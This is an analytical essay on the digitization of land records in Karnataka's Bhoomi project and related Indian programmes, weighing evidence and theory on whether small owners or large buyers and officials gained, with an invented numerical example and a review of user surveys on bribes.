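# Who gained when land records were digitized, and what it suggests about AI and state data

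## What a land record is and what computerization changed

Land records are government documents that list who holds each piece of land, how large it is, who farms it, and any debts or disputes over it. In South Asia most of them began as tax registers, and local officials kept them by hand for generations. Starting in the 1990s, governments in India, Pakistan and elsewhere copied them into databases. Supporters expected fewer bribes, easier loans and safer rights for small owners, while critics expected developers, officials and large landowners to take most of the benefit. The debate also matters for the many other kinds of government data that AI systems can now read and link, because land records are an early and very large example of a state making handwritten information about its citizens searchable.

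The best-known project is Bhoomi ("land"), which the southern Indian state of Karnataka launched in 2000.

### The papers behind a plot

The record of rights is the government's list of who holds, and sometimes who farms, each plot in a village. In Karnataka, the revenue department keeps this record, called the RTC (Record of Rights, Tenancy and Crops). Its thirteen columns cover the plot's number, area, soil and irrigation, the land tax due, the owners and their shares, the latest change of ownership, loans and court cases, the cultivators, and the crop.

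The deed registry belongs to a different department. A buyer and seller, or a borrower and lender, bring a signed document to a sub-registrar, who collects stamp duty, registers the document and keeps a copy. Registration does not certify that the seller owned the property. In Karnataka the registration department is not even required to check earlier deeds, according to *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records*, a draft study of the state by the Indian Institute for Human Settlements. The draft appeared in July 2025, and its figures are mostly from 2024.

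The village map shows boundaries. Surveyors drew Karnataka's original maps between 1863 and 1890, and a survey between 1920 and 1940 added the subdivisions within plots. Mutation is the official change of a name or share in the record of rights after a sale, inheritance or gift. Until a mutation goes through, the record of rights still lists the seller, even though the deed registry holds proof of the buyer's purchase.

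None of this settles who owns the land. Title in India is presumptive, meaning that a court accepts an entry in the record of rights as true until somebody proves otherwise. The colonial state built the record to find out whom to tax and the registry to preserve documents, and neither guaranteed ownership. An owner in a dispute therefore assembles old deeds, tax receipts and evidence of possession, and a rival with a better chain of papers can win. Bhoomi did not change this. Chawla, the state's secretary for e-governance, writes in *Bhoomi*, his account of the project, that the RTC "has only a presumptive value". Under a guaranteed title, he explains, the state would vouch for the database and compensate an owner who lost land despite the guarantee.

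### A request for a copy

In the late 1990s, a farmer whose bank asked for a copy of the RTC before giving her a crop loan had to find the village accountant. He was one of about 9,000 in the state, looked after three or four villages, and was often travelling. The state's rules, which a property-law blog reproduces in *RTC & MUTATIONS* (2007), required him to draw up the preliminary record partly from "his own knowledge" and made him personally responsible for its custody. The public could not inspect the record. According to Chawla, getting a copy took between 3 and 30 days, depending on how badly the farmer needed it and how large a bribe she paid.

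Under Bhoomi, she goes instead to a kiosk at the office of her taluk, or sub-district. The project covered 177 taluks. She gives an owner's name or a plot number, watches the entry on a second screen facing her, pays Rs 15 (about 33 US cents at the time), and leaves with a signed printout in 5 to 30 minutes. The trip is longer and the fee is higher than the old official fee of Rs 2, but early users reported far fewer bribes.

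To computerize its land records, the state had to copy some 20 million of them, covering 6.7 million farmers. Private firms typed them in. Village accountants then compared every printed page with the handwritten register and signed it, and their superiors checked samples, from 30 percent for revenue inspectors down to 1 percent for the head of the district. These checks tested only whether the database matched the paper, so if an accountant had falsified the register ten years earlier, the database kept the false entry. Chawla reprints a press quotation about an accountant in northern Karnataka who had put 32 farmers' plots in his own name and sold them all just before Bhoomi began. The quotation is about a single case and doesn't name the district, but a dishonest record keeper who knows that entries will soon be harder to change has an incentive to change them first.

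As each taluk finished, the government declared that only the computer printout was legally valid. *Best Practices Study on Land Resources Management in India*, by Mishra, Ahmed and Rabha, reports that amended rules ended the handwritten RTC's validity across the state on 13 June 2002. This immediately broke the accountants' monopoly on copies, but anyone whose entry the typists had got wrong now had to go to the taluk office to correct it.

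### A sale

Suppose the same farmer sold two of her five acres under the paper system. She and the buyer registered the deed, and the sub-registrar's office sent the taluk office a paper notice called a J-slip, usually late. The buyer asked the village accountant for a mutation. The accountant was supposed to notify everyone with an interest in the plot and post a notice in the village. If nobody objected within 30 days, a revenue inspector updated the record. Chawla writes that accountants often skipped the notices, kept no trace of them, and let the update drag on for one to two years. Surveyors had to split the plot on the map separately (*phodi*, or *podi*), which could take years more.

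Bhoomi moved the beginning and the end of this process to a computer. The buyer applies at a counter in the taluk office and gets a number. Software prints the notices. The village accountant still carries them to the parties and collects their acknowledgements, and the revenue inspector still decides, after 30 days, whether to approve the change. Staff then scan the order and the notices, and the inspector logs in with a thumbprint to confirm the entry. A deputy checks it against the paper file before the software updates the RTC, and a log records who carried out each step.

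Staff handle applications in order of arrival, and after 50 days without a decision the buyer can take the case to another officer. Mishra and colleagues say the queue is meant to keep staff from serving rich and influential people first. It does limit that, but it governs only the order of decisions, so an inspector can still find fault with a stranger's application more readily than with a friend's. Chawla acknowledges that much of the old mutation process survived and that officers kept a lot of discretion in it. He also reports that completed mutations rose from about 0.55 million a year to nearly a million, and takes this as a sign of public approval. The rise might equally reflect staff clearing a backlog.

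So officials lost control over issuing copies of the record, but they still served notices, heard objections, noted crops, corrected errors and approved changes. A secure login does little to prevent misconduct by the official authorized to use it. Upadhyaya (2026) reported in the newspaper *Kannada Prabha* that in August 2026 Justice Veerappa of the state's anti-corruption ombudsman said a former assistant commissioner had used her digital signature to upload fake mutation orders, in a case about 62 acres near Bengaluru, the state capital. Three months later, in the same newspaper, Hruthin (2026) described an alleged scheme to use forged papers to move 15 acres of farmers' land, worth about Rs 450 million, into a village assistant's name. These are allegations, and two cases can't establish how common such fraud is. But they show a weakness in the design, because a thumbprint or signature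 identifies who made an entry without verifying that the entry is true.

### Bhoomi today

The largest later change was the link to the deed offices. From 2006 these offices sent the J-slip as an electronic file, and in 2011 the state joined the two systems properly. Mishra and colleagues list 31,862 J-slip registrations for 2011 and 453,941 for 2012. Today all 257 sub-registrars' offices have the link. For farmland, the seller's name comes straight from Bhoomi, and nobody can type in another. Registering the deed also starts the mutation without an application from the buyer. The software blocks sales of government land, sales of more acres than the seller has, and sales of land that the state granted to members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes (historically excluded groups) on condition that they not sell it.

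As a result, a farmer whose name is missing from the RTC can no longer sell the land, even though courts still only presume the record is correct until someone proves otherwise. Heirs whose dead father is still the listed owner must get the record changed before they can sell. If a typist marked a private plot as government land, the owner cannot register a sale until the revenue department corrects the entry.

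The system is now fast, according to the revenue department's own figures. In early 2024, a mutation with a seven-day notice period took 9.4 days on average, and one that needed no notice took less than a day. Since April 2024, the state has described mutations that need no notice, including those for mortgages and court orders, as automatic, but a revenue inspector still approves each one in the workflow described in *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records*.

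The computerized records are not always accurate. The database holds 19.1 million RTCs with about 40 million owner entries. When village officers went through the entries to link them to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, they marked about 4.8 million of the listed owners, or roughly 12 percent, as dead. Another 340,000 entries were for land that the government already owned or had acquired. In a survey of 100 plots in two villages, a quarter of the RTCs had some error, mostly minor. The researchers chose those villages together with the revenue department, so the survey is not a reliable measure of errors across the state and probably understates them.

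The maps are further behind. Chawla, whose figures run to December 2006, wrote that Bhoomi was already updating text and map together. Yet between 700,000 and 900,000 plots are still divided in the RTC but not on the map, so their owners have a number and an area but no official boundary. Sellers of part of a plot must now supply a sketch before the sale, which should stop the backlog from growing. As of July 2024, the state had digitized and located 58 percent of its subdivision maps. A drive to clear the backlog has not reached everyone. In July 2026, the newspaper *Udayavani* reported that the problem affected 500 acres and more than 150 families in the village of Yadtadi.

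Bhoomi tracks only farmland, which leaves a gap at the edge of towns. Once an owner converts a plot to building use, a separate village or city database should take over, but Bhoomi isn't linked to those databases and still holds about 6.2 million owner entries for converted land. The draft study warns that the same plot could therefore be sold more than once. The gap is also where land is most expensive, and Bengaluru and the districts around it account for 65 percent of the cases pending in the state's revenue courts.

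The state is responding by joining more data together. In its 2026–27 budget, it proposed putting the farmland, survey, deed, village and town databases on one map-based platform, according to the trade site PropNewsTime. In November 2026, Nagaraja (2026) described in *Kannada Prabha* a new form of RTC that will carry the farmer's details, photograph and Aadhaar information alongside the crop. *Pouthi ಖಾತೆ ನಿಯಮಗಳಲ್ಲಿ ಸಡಿಲಿಕೆ* (Manjula, 2026) reports that the state began letting heirs who live elsewhere submit their inheritance papers online that month. This may reduce the number of dead people still listed as owners.

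### Andhra Pradesh took the other half

Karnataka's neighbour Andhra Pradesh instead began by computerizing its deed offices, through the CARD project (Computer-aided Administration of the Registration Department) in the late 1990s. Software valued the property, calculated the stamp duty, stored an image of the deed and searched the index for earlier sales and mortgages on the same property. Revenue officials continued to keep the village records of rights.

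The two projects therefore changed different things. CARD let lenders find out faster whether a property already carried a registered mortgage, so economists have studied whether it affected bank credit. It did not help farmers who needed a copy of the village record or a mutation. Early Bhoomi helped with those requests but not with mortgage checks. A finding about one project is weak evidence about the other, even though both are called land record computerization.

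### What there is to gain, and for whom

The clearest gain is that people no longer have to pay bribes for copies of the RTC. Chawla estimated that this saved them over Rs 800 million a year, after subtracting the Rs 15 fee. The next gain is in credit, because farmers could not get a loan without an RTC, and Karnataka's bank branches were lending them about Rs 40 billion a year when he wrote. Landowners may also gain rent if a secure record lets them lease out land with less fear that the tenant will claim it. Tenants may gain nothing, since Chawla concedes that Bhoomi does little for people who farm others' land without legal rights.

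Public payments also depend on the record. Nearly a million Karnataka farmers a year insured their crops, paying Rs 420 million in premiums and collecting Rs 2,960 million. Under the paper system, village accountants sold false crop entries, often to richer farmers. Bhoomi made the crop entry in the RTC the only acceptable proof. This helps honest claimants if the entry is right, but the 2025 draft study found that crop details are often wrong or out of date.

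A less obvious gain is information about other people. The old register was closed, but anyone can now look up any plot, and the project's stated objectives included letting banks and private companies use the database. A small owner can check her own entry, and a developer can search a whole village for plots to buy. Karnataka has since cut free public viewing of registered deeds to the first page or two, after thieves used deeds to steal identities. Finally, people can gain the land itself if they can get an entry changed or find an owner whose papers are weak.

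Three terms help sort these outcomes. Legibility, in the political scientist James Scott's sense, is how easily an outsider, especially the state, can read and use facts about people and land. Elite capture happens when people who already have wealth, office or connections take the benefits of a programme. Dispossession is the loss of land, or of a recognized claim to it, against the holder's will or without fair payment. Elite capture can happen without dispossession. For example, if large owners get all the new loans, small owners miss a benefit but keep their fields.

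Much of the statistical evidence on who gained comes from comparing places that digitized early with places that digitized later, which is possible because governments rarely digitize everywhere at once. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose lending rises from 100 to 130 in places that got computers early, and over the same years from 100 to 115 in places still waiting. The estimated effect is (130 − 100) − (115 − 100) = 15. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere, such as a good harvest or a national credit boom. The estimate is valid only if, without computers, lending in the early places would have changed by the same amount as in the late ones. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether lending in the two groups moved in parallel before the early places digitized.

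The assumption fails if officials pick the most promising places first, or if something else, such as a new road, arrives along with the computers. The estimate is also wrong if people act before the computers arrive, as the accountant who sold up before Bhoomi supposedly did, or if customers from late places use the early offices. When the roll-out has many waves, places that already have computers can end up as the baseline for later ones, which distorts the estimate if effects build up over time. Bhoomi is hard to study this way because it began in four pilot taluks, added one in each of the 27 districts, and then went live in the remaining 146 together. The early group was therefore small and hand-picked, and the late group offers little variation in timing. An average effect of 15 can come from a small rise for every borrower or a very large one for a few big landowners. Telling these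 apart requires data on individual borrowers.

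## Why readable records could help small owners or large buyers

People who argue about computerized land records mostly agree that the paper system treated small farmers badly, but they disagree about why. Opening the register ends the problem if the cause was an official who sold access to it, but may make the problem worse if the cause was that other people had more money and better lawyers. A farmer whose claim nobody recorded gains nothing from a faster printout, and she may lose if officials begin to treat the register as complete.

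### The official who holds the register

The optimistic case starts with the village accountant's monopoly on copies of the RTC. Chawla puts the usual bribe at Rs 100 to Rs 2,000, and at up to Rs 10,000 for an ambiguously worded entry. An ambiguous entry helps someone who means to dispute a neighbour's share, so a small owner could lose much more from a closed register than the price of a copy. Chawla and Bhatnagar (2010), in *Online Delivery of Land Titles to Rural Farmers in Karnataka, India*, argue that openness lets citizens challenge corrupt and arbitrary decisions, and that good design leaves officials with less discretion.

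Secrecy could also help private lenders. India TV quoted a woman who said that wealthy families used to lend at ruinous interest with land documents as security, then take the land, often illegally, when borrowers defaulted. Even when borrowers repaid, she said, many lenders tricked those who could not read into putting a thumbprint on a sale document. The victims could not fight in court because they did not have the records. This is one person's account, but it suggests that powerful people also benefited from unreadable records.

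Whether the poor gain most from opening the register depends on how gains are measured. If accountants charged according to need, as a monopolist would, they took more from a man borrowing Rs 200,000 than from a woman borrowing Rs 5,000. A flat fee of Rs 15 then saves him more rupees, though it probably saves her a larger share of her income. Friends of the accountant may save nothing, because they may not have paid before.

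The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto (2001) made a larger claim about credit in *The Mystery of Capital*. He and his colleagues estimated that developing and formerly communist countries held $9.3 trillion of "dead capital", meaning houses, land and other assets that people could use but not borrow against. Woodruff (2001), in his *Review of de Soto's The Mystery of Capital*, summarizes the argument that these people lack credit because they hold their property informally and cannot offer it as collateral, not because they own too little.

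The argument is that readable records help owners borrow from lenders who don't know them. Everyone in a village may know who owns the field by the river, but a bank in the city doesn't, so it lends only to people it knows or not at all. If a public record lists the owner and any existing debts in a standard form, the bank can lend to someone it has never met. De Soto adds that owners lose their anonymity in exchange, since creditors can now find them and authorities can put a claim on their property.

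It is unclear how much of de Soto's argument applies to Bhoomi. He is writing about legal title, but the RTC only creates a presumption of ownership, so a bank that relies on it still risks a court finding that someone else owns the land. Clearer records also don't create new savings, so if a bank has a fixed sum to lend, they may change who gets loans without raising the total. Collateral is useful to a bank only because the bank can take it, so a farmer who becomes able to mortgage her field could also lose it to the bank.

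De Soto thinks that only a few people in poor countries profit from property today, those who have "expert lawyers, insider connections" and the patience to get through the red tape. If he is right, a simple public record should make lawyers and connections matter less, but his critics expect it to make them matter more.

### Equal access and unequal use

The best-known critic is Michael Gurstein, who directed a research centre in Vancouver on how communities use information technology. In *Open Data*, Gurstein (2010) warned of a "data divide" that would remain even after everyone had access, because people also need to be able to do something with what they find, which he called "effective use". He published the argument as a journal article in 2011, asking in its title whether open data ends up "empowering the empowered".

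Land records were Gurstein's main example. In a passage that Clift (2010) forwarded to a mailing list on open government, Gurstein draws on fieldwork in Bangalore (now Bengaluru) to describe how well-off people used the new database. They sent surveyors and lawyers to challenge titles, exploited gaps and clerical mistakes, and worked out whom to bribe. He writes that access was equal, but that the ability to benefit from it was "directly proportional to the already existing resources" of the user. He compares this to the old story of the pauper and the millionaire who are equally free to buy a printing press.

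Gurstein thought this outcome was likely where nobody helps poorer users, but he did not think it inevitable, and he was not against open data. He said these users would need affordable internet access, data in their own language, professional help in interpreting it, and training. His position is easier to test than the slogan suggests, because it implies that the same database should do less harm where people get that help.

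*Seeing Like a Geek* (Slee, 2012) argues that making data free weakens whoever used to control it and raises the value of whatever people use with it, just as cheaper fish raises the demand for chips. With land records, those other things are capital, legal skill and the ability to process entries in bulk.

De Soto, then, treats readable records as a substitute for lawyers, while Slee treats them as a complement. Both can be right about different tasks. A farmer no longer needs an intermediary to get a copy of her own RTC, but a company assembling fifty acres from thirty owners needs its lawyers as much as before and can now give them far more work.

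Slee also expects the winners to be few and large. A dealer's knowledge of one area is an advantage only there, while a firm that has already paid for the staff and software to search a database can search another district at almost no extra cost. In his example, Brandon, Manitoba, published the tax assessment of every property. Local estate agents learned little, but marketers who had never been there could now judge how wealthy each resident was.

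*Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) argues more generally that technology multiplies what people can already do, and therefore can't make up for what they lack. Toyama asks the reader to imagine a researcher and a very poor farmer who each get an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher will raise more because she has the education, confidence and contacts. As a made-up example, suppose a landlord can get 10 units of use out of a land record, a poor neighbour can get 1, and software triples both. The landlord now gets 30 and the neighbour 3, so both are better off, but the gap has grown from 9 to 27.

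The amplifier argument probably understates the danger for land. In the case of charity appeals, the researcher's success takes nothing from the farmer, but someone who buys a field cheaply gains at the seller's expense. The argument also has difficulty explaining Bhoomi's clearest success. Toyama holds that technology will not turn things around where officials are corrupt, yet the kiosks took the trade in copies away from accountants who did not want to give it up. He could reply that the state's senior officials had the will and the capacity, and that the software amplified those. That seems fair, but the theory will fit any outcome unless one decides beforehand whose intentions count.

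*The Importance of Open Data Critiques* (eaves.ca, 2013) answers the critics. It grants that new information creates winners and losers, but points out that firms selling data portals compete to make them usable by the widest possible audience. For land records this helps only so far, because a better website makes an entry easier to read but doesn't reduce the cost of a lawyer.

The critics also have less evidence than the number of citations suggests. Maynooth University's *Four critiques of open data initiatives* (2013) describes Karnataka as an often-cited case of open data working against the poor. But Gurstein and Slee both rely on fieldwork by the same small group of researchers, and later summaries rely on Gurstein. *Open data meets data justice* (Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan, 2026) reports research in which open government programmes gave more power to big market players, even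 where the aim was to empower vulnerable groups. The paper is theoretical and covers open data in general, so it shows that the concern persists but adds no new evidence about land.

### An invented example with 2,000 plots

The numbers that follow are invented, except that Rs 15 is the kiosk fee and Rs 500 falls within Chawla's range for a bribe.

Suppose a buyer wants cheap land in an area with 2,000 plots, each with a different owner. He looks for owners in difficulty by checking the RTC for heavy loans or court cases. Each check costs Rs 500 with paper records and Rs 15 online, so checking every plot would cost Rs 1,000,000 with paper records and Rs 30,000 online. If one owner in a hundred is desperate enough to sell for Rs 40,000 less than the land is worth, the buyer would gain Rs 800,000 from twenty purchases, before search costs. With paper records he would lose Rs 200,000 overall,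 so he wouldn't start the search, but online he would make Rs 770,000.

In general, the search pays when

p × G > c

where p is the share of plots that yield a bargain, G is the gain on each bargain, and c is the cost of one check. Here p × G = 0.01 × 40,000 = Rs 400, so any price below Rs 400 makes the search worthwhile. At Rs 15, a single bargain among the 2,000 plots would cover the cost.

Now suppose that each of the 2,000 owners needs one copy of her own record. Each saves Rs 485, and together they save Rs 970,000. After subtracting the Rs 800,000 that the twenty sellers lose, owners as a group are Rs 170,000 better off, or Rs 85 each on average. A survey that reported only this average would be accurate, but it would not show that 1,980 owners gained Rs 485 each while twenty lost Rs 39,515 each.

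| Who | Change in rupees when the record goes online |
|---|---|
| 2,000 owners, on copies of their own records | +970,000 |
| 20 of those owners, on the sale of their land | −800,000 |
| The buyer, after paying for his search | +770,000 |
| Village accountants, in lost bribes | −1,000,000 |
| The state, in fees | +60,000 |

The column adds up to zero because bribes, fees and underpriced land are all transfers from one person to another. Any gain to society as a whole comes from things the example leaves out, such as days no longer spent waiting for the accountant. But the same price cut raises both the benefit to ordinary owners and the amount the buyer captures, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

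Two of the assumptions matter a lot. The first is that nobody outbids the buyer. If several firms run the same search, they will find the same twenty owners and compete for their land. Once competition pushes the discount below Rs 1,500 a plot, the search no longer pays, even online. Readable records could therefore protect people who have to sell in a hurry. Slee's point about fixed costs makes this protection less likely, since it suggests that only a few firms will be searching. So does the content of the RTC, because buyers can use it to find owners in trouble, but sellers can't use it to find out what similar land has fetched.

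The other assumption is that the twenty owners would have been left alone under the paper system. A local moneylender may have known all along who was in trouble, without paying for a copy, and may have driven a harder bargain. If so, the database has changed who takes advantage of the owners but left them no worse off.

The state could keep the record open but charge Rs 15 for the first few copies and more than Rs 400 for each one after that. By the same arithmetic, screening would become unprofitable, while farmers would hardly notice the change. Slee favours similar experiments, with licences and selective release of data, and complains that the open data movement rules them out by insisting on identical terms for everyone. A buyer could get around the higher charge by paying twenty people to search for him, so the state would also have to check who was asking.

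### Claims that do not fit the form

The owners discussed so far all appear in the land records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott is concerned with people whose claims the records have no way to show. Tax officials wanted one person to be responsible for the tax on each piece of land, but village custom rarely assigned land that way.

Scott invents a village to show this, based on practices in Southeast Asia. Families have the right to farm particular plots, but every seven years the village redistributes the land according to family size. After the main harvest, anyone may graze animals anywhere on the land. When a tree falls, the trunk belongs to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to any poorer villager who carries them off. A cadastral map, which shows plot boundaries and ties each plot to an owner in a register, has no place for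 most of these rights. When the state imposes such a map, it keeps the right that looks most like ownership, and the others lose legal force. Scott writes that the new system made matters clearer for "the tax official and the land speculator" than for local people, who already understood their arrangements.

Some of Scott's history also supports Gurstein's argument. In colonial Vietnam, secretaries and interpreters who understood the French land paperwork sometimes became landlords over whole villages of people who thought they had cleared free land. But Johnson's *From Open Data to Information Justice* shows how the two arguments differ. Privilege can enter a dataset when officials build it, or later, because some users are better equipped than others. Legal aid might fix the later problem, but it does much less for a woman whose grazing right is not in the record.

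Scott recognizes that custom can be harsh. In a severe famine, his invented village sends away wives who have not yet had children. He also accepts that a state needs readable information to vaccinate people as well as to tax them. He anticipates both sides of the argument about Bhoomi when he writes that legibility ends "local monopolies of information" while creating "new positional advantages" for people who can read the new format.

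Scott's argument applies less directly to computerization than people who cite it tend to assume. Officials had simplified Karnataka's land rights on paper long before anyone typed them into a database. A computer also doesn't require one owner per plot, since Bhoomi holds about two owner entries for each RTC. But computerization can make the simplified record harder to work around. Under the old system, the register was one paper among several, and an accountant who knew the village could allow for what it left out. Those omissions matter more once the state accepts only the printout and software blocks any sale that doesn't match it. Scott observes that an error in an official document can have "far more power" than an unreported truth. Raman, in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*, adds that state offices often hold several conflicting records of the same land, so much depends on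 which one a court will accept.

### What would tell these arguments apart

A fall in bribes for copies would tell us little about whether small owners or large buyers gained. Chawla expects such a fall, but it would also fit Slee's general point that free data weakens gatekeepers. (On Bhoomi itself, Slee quotes a 2007 publication that reported more bribes after digitization.) A rise in total bank lending, which economists have looked for in Andhra Pradesh, is not much better evidence, because it doesn't show who received the loans. De Soto would expect the new loans to go to small owners who had never borrowed from a bank, while Gurstein would expect them to go to people who already had accountants and collateral.

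Search logs would be better evidence. If the database mainly frees farmers from depending on the accountant, most searches should come from owners looking up their own plots. If it mainly serves buyers, a small number of users should make a large share of the searches, mostly for land they don't own. Sale prices would be better still. Researchers could compare what owners with debts or court cases receive with what their neighbours get for similar land, before and after the records open. The gap should shrink if open records bring in more bidders, and grow if they help a few firms find owners under pressure to sell. Either effect should be largest at the edge of growing cities, where land is valuable enough to justify the effort of searching.

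None of this would detect the losses Scott describes, because the people who suffer them are missing from the database. Researchers would have to go to villages, ask who farms, grazes and inherits each piece of land, and compare the answers with the record. If Scott is right, tenants and users of common land should end up worse off even where no developer is buying.

Researchers could test Gurstein's argument against Scott's by giving training and free legal help to some villages, chosen at random, and not to others. If Gurstein is right, poorer owners in the villages with help should catch up. If Scott is right, the help should make little difference to people with unrecorded claims until the state changes the form or accepts other kinds of evidence.

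According to LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore*, the lobby for digital titles included large developers and venture capitalists, who were finding it hard to assemble big tracts of land. Their lobbying is good evidence that they expected to gain, but poor evidence that anyone else lost. In the invented example, the buyer and 1,980 of the 2,000 farmers would have had good reason to support the change.

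## What users reported about bribes, fees and waiting

Between 2002 and 2008, researchers asked thousands of people in Karnataka and other Indian states what land records had cost them before and after computerization. These surveys are the main evidence for a fall in bribes, the benefit supporters promised first. They consistently found that hardly anyone paid a bribe for a copy at a Bhoomi kiosk. Their estimates of how much farmers saved differ, and they contain much less information about mutations, which officials could still delay or refuse.

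### Copies from the kiosk

The Public Affairs Centre, a Bangalore group that rates public services, surveyed kiosk users in 2002 at the request of the Karnataka government. Its founder, Samuel Paul, explains in DQ Week's *'Bhoomi' project earns top marks* that officials wanted an independent study to "lend credibility to the findings". *Issues in E-Government Systems Implementation and Evaluation* (2005), from the business school IIM Bangalore, reprints the main results. It reports that 66 percent of users had paid bribes under the paper system and 3 percent under Bhoomi. About 60 percent had needed to see two to four officials under the old system, while 79 percent of Bhoomi users dealt only with the kiosk staff. Bhoomi users queued for 27 minutes on average, and 28 percent had to come more than once.

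The same article describes a smaller survey, partly funded by the central government, in which Rahul De, a professor at the school, questioned 63 kiosk users in three districts. Nine in ten found the system easy to use, and 81 percent said their documents had no errors, against 74 percent in the Centre's survey. But De's respondents queued for about 75 minutes, nearly three times as long as the Centre's, and spent an average of Rs 47 on travel. The sample is so small that one or two busy kiosks may explain the longer wait. De gives no bribe rate of his own, and he lists the idea that such systems reduce corruption among the hypotheses he still wanted to examine.

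The Public Affairs Centre also estimated that Bhoomi was saving farmers Rs 895 million a year in bribes. That is about Rs 107 a copy, based on IIM Bangalore's figure of 700,000 copies a month. A larger survey from the same year suggests that this estimate is far too high.

That survey came from LBSNAA, the academy that trains India's senior civil servants. Its researchers interviewed 1,478 people for the central Ministry of Rural Development in February and March 2002, covering all ten taluks of Gulbarga, a district in northern Karnataka. They were not fully independent of the project, since they consulted revenue officials on the questionnaire and gave Chawla the main credit for Bhoomi's success in their preface. Even so, their results are less favourable to Bhoomi than the Centre's. Under the paper system, about half of the respondents had paid between Rs 10 and Rs 25 for a copy, a fifth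 had paid the official fee or nothing, and only 3 percent had paid more than Rs 100. The average was roughly Rs 30, taking the middle of each range. Sixty percent had received their copy within a day, which is hard to reconcile with Chawla's account of waits between 3 and 30 days.

A farmer who went to the new kiosk in person spent Rs 48 on average, and the trip took a little over four hours. So the typical farmer in Gulbarga replaced a small bribe with somewhat higher spending on state fees and bus fares. The farmers who clearly saved money were those who had faced large bribe demands, such as one from Chincholi taluk who said the customary bribe was up to Rs 500. The state also charged by the plot, so a farmer with 17 plots paid Rs 255 for a full set. The study later appeared in *Economic and Political Weekly*, and The Communication Initiative's *Evaluation of Computerisation of Land Records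 in Karnataka* quotes its conclusion that distance and power cuts left "very limited net savings to farmers".

In Gulbarga, getting a copy through another person was cheaper than going in person. It cost Rs 25 on average, because a neighbour could take four or five requests to town and split the fare among them. Some landless people earned a little money by making these trips. Later surveys treat the use of "agents" as a sign of trouble, and it often is, but an agent can also be someone who collects copies for several people in one trip.

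In 2006, a team from the Indian Institute of Management, Ahmedabad, questioned 242 Bhoomi users in seven districts, with funding from the World Bank and the central government. Bhatnagar and Singh published the results in 2010 in *Assessing the Impact of E-Government*. About 30 percent of the users had paid bribes under the paper system, and fewer than 1 percent still did. Travel costs had gone up here too, and users reported losing Rs 36 more in wages than before because they had to travel further.

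Three surveys of the same state's paper system give very different estimates of how common overpayment and bribery were. About 80 percent of people in Gulbarga had paid more than the official fee, while 66 percent of the Public Affairs Centre's respondents and 30 percent of the Ahmedabad team's had paid a bribe. Wording may explain part of the gap, since a farmer who handed over Rs 20 for a Rs 2 copy may not think of it as a bribe. Memory may explain some of the rest, because by 2006 the paper system had been gone for about four years. The surveys agree much more closely about the kiosks, where almost everyone paid Rs 15 and no more, so the low bribe rate under Bhoomi is far better established than the size of the fall.

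### Small farmers and large ones

The Gulbarga study is the only one of these surveys to report what farmers had paid by size of landholding. It found that 22.4 percent of marginal farmers, who in Indian statistics have less than a hectare, had paid more than Rs 50 for a copy, compared with 11.3 percent of large farmers. The study argued that the old system favoured the rich, and described a flat fee of Rs 15 as "a case of technology bringing equity".

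The figure of 22.4 percent for marginal farmers who paid more than Rs 50 is almost certainly a misprint, because the four percentages for marginal farmers add up to 109. The other three correspond to 23, 56 and 17 of the 111 marginal farmers in the sample, which leaves 15, or 13.5 percent, who could have paid more than Rs 50. That correction also brings the farm-size figures into line with the district total of 13.6 percent.

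| Farm size | Paid nothing or the official fee | Paid more than Rs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 20.7% | 13.5% (corrected from 22.4%) |
| Small | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| Semi-medium | 21.4% | 14.5% |
| Medium | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| Large | 26.2% | 11.3% |

With the correction, marginal farmers paid high bribes about as often as everyone else. Large farmers were somewhat more likely to get a copy free or at the official price, but the difference could be due to chance in groups of this size. The interviews do support the idea that the most powerful people were favoured. The researchers heard that village accountants never charged influential people, and found that many large farmers opposed the new system. They also heard of accountants who gave free copies to the poor. For most people in between, the bribe seems closer to a standard price than a charge based on wealth, although Rs 20 was a bigger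 loss to a poorer family.

Small farmers were slower to use the kiosks. By March 2002, 41 percent of marginal farmers had obtained a computerized copy, compared with 52 percent of large farmers. Marginal farmers were also less likely to have heard of the new system. Some had to visit the village accountant anyway, because they didn't know the plot number they needed at the kiosk.

There is less evidence on caste, literacy and sex. The Gulbarga researchers recorded that 9 percent of respondents belonged to the Scheduled Castes and 26 percent were illiterate, but they broke payments down only by taluk and farm size. DQ Week reports that in the Public Affairs Centre's survey, two-thirds of users managed the kiosk without help, up from a quarter under the paper system, though a third still needed help. Chawla acknowledges that illiterate farmers struggled with the application forms for mutations.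 The Communication Initiative quotes an e-governance expert at Manchester University who thought that men were benefiting more than women and the rich more than the poor. The expert may well have been right, but none of these surveys measured those differences.

### Why mutations are different

A kiosk clerk has little chance to demand a bribe for a copy of a land record, because the farmer knows the price and anyone can fetch the copy for her. A mutation, which updates the record to show a new owner, still depends on an official's judgement. The buyer has no other office to go to, and he can't easily tell an honest delay from one meant to make him pay a bribe.

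Under the paper system, according to LBSNAA, nobody in Gulbarga got a mutation without paying a bribe. The average bribe was Rs 651, more than twenty times the average for a copy, and some people paid Rs 5,000. Most mutations went through within three months. Only 0.4 percent took more than a year, so the delays of one to two years that Chawla describes were rare, at least in this district.

The Gulbarga study has no matching figure for mutations under Bhoomi. Only four of the ten taluks were processing them online when the researchers arrived. The team followed the procedure in one of the four, Sedam, and found that it took less than two months, but did not collect data on what people were now paying. The study's conclusion that computerization made land transactions "less expensive" is therefore based on opinion.

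People also had reason to expect bribes to continue. In Sedam, a change needed the thumbprints of the revenue inspector, his superior at the taluk office and finally the tahsildar, who runs the office and was often away. De points out that involving the tahsildar moved power from village accountants and revenue inspectors to higher officials. He thought this could lengthen the review and, in some cases, increase corruption. He adds that farmers who had a good relationship with their accountant lost access to somebody with influence. According to India TV, Chawla himself accepted that people could still bribe the officials who processed land sales and the witnesses who identified the sellers.

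The best numbers on mutations come from outside Karnataka. Between August 2007 and March 2008, eleven market research firms surveyed users of three government services in twelve states, following a design by the Ahmedabad team. The central government paid for the surveys and wanted the results before expanding its national computerization plan. The Department of Information Technology's *Impact Assessment of e-Governance Projects* (2008) reports the findings. The twelve states did not include Karnataka or Andhra Pradesh, and only five had computerized mutations.

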